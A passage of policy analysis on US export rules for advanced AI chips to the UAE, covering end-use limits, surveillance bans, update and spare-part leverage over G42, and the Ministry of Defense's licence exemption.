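End-use terms could forbid certain applications regardless of the number of chips. The general export rules still restrict use in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, even for approved users. But the July rule ended a restriction that mattered for conventional arms by taking the UAE off BIS's list of countries of missile concern. Before that, an exporter could need a license for otherwise uncontrolled goods meant for Emirati missiles or drones with a range of at least 300 kilometers.

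The same rule made it easier for Emirati government agencies to receive goods that the US controls for "crime control" reasons, a category that includes police equipment. It did not add a ban on using AI chips for domestic surveillance. Humain's license could contain such a ban, but its conditions are secret.

A ban would be difficult to enforce in either country. American inspectors would have to find out what a Gulf security service was doing on its own machines, perhaps underground. They might learn of a violation from a defector or a journalist, but they are unlikely to discover one on a routine visit.

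### Updates and spare parts

A supplier can pressure a buyer long after delivery if the buyer needs its help to keep the machines running. AI chips need software to control them, and new versions fix faults, close security holes and support new kinds of models. The July rule requires licenses for some of this software and related technical information, as well as for the chips, but exempts approved users. If G42's approval lapsed in April 2027, some updates might need a license again, though software that Nvidia lets anyone download would probably remain available.

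The rule has no separate terms for spare parts. A replacement AI chip counts as an advanced chip, so G42 can import one freely while its approval lasts. Fans and cables are easy to buy elsewhere.

Withholding updates and parts would not prevent G42 from running the machines with its old software and working parts from broken servers. The pressure would build over months or years, which might bring G42 back to negotiations but would not stop a training run already under way.

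### The Ministry of Defense

As a state-owned company, EDGE still needs a license to import advanced chips, but the Ministry of Defense, which buys EDGE's weapons, does not. American officials normally learn a military customer's plans from its license application, and the ministry no longer has to file one.

G42's approval is due to expire in April, which will give the US government a natural opportunity to ask the company for limits on volume or use. The ministry's approval has no expiry date, so to stop the ministry's shipments, the US government would have to amend the rule or find another legal power.
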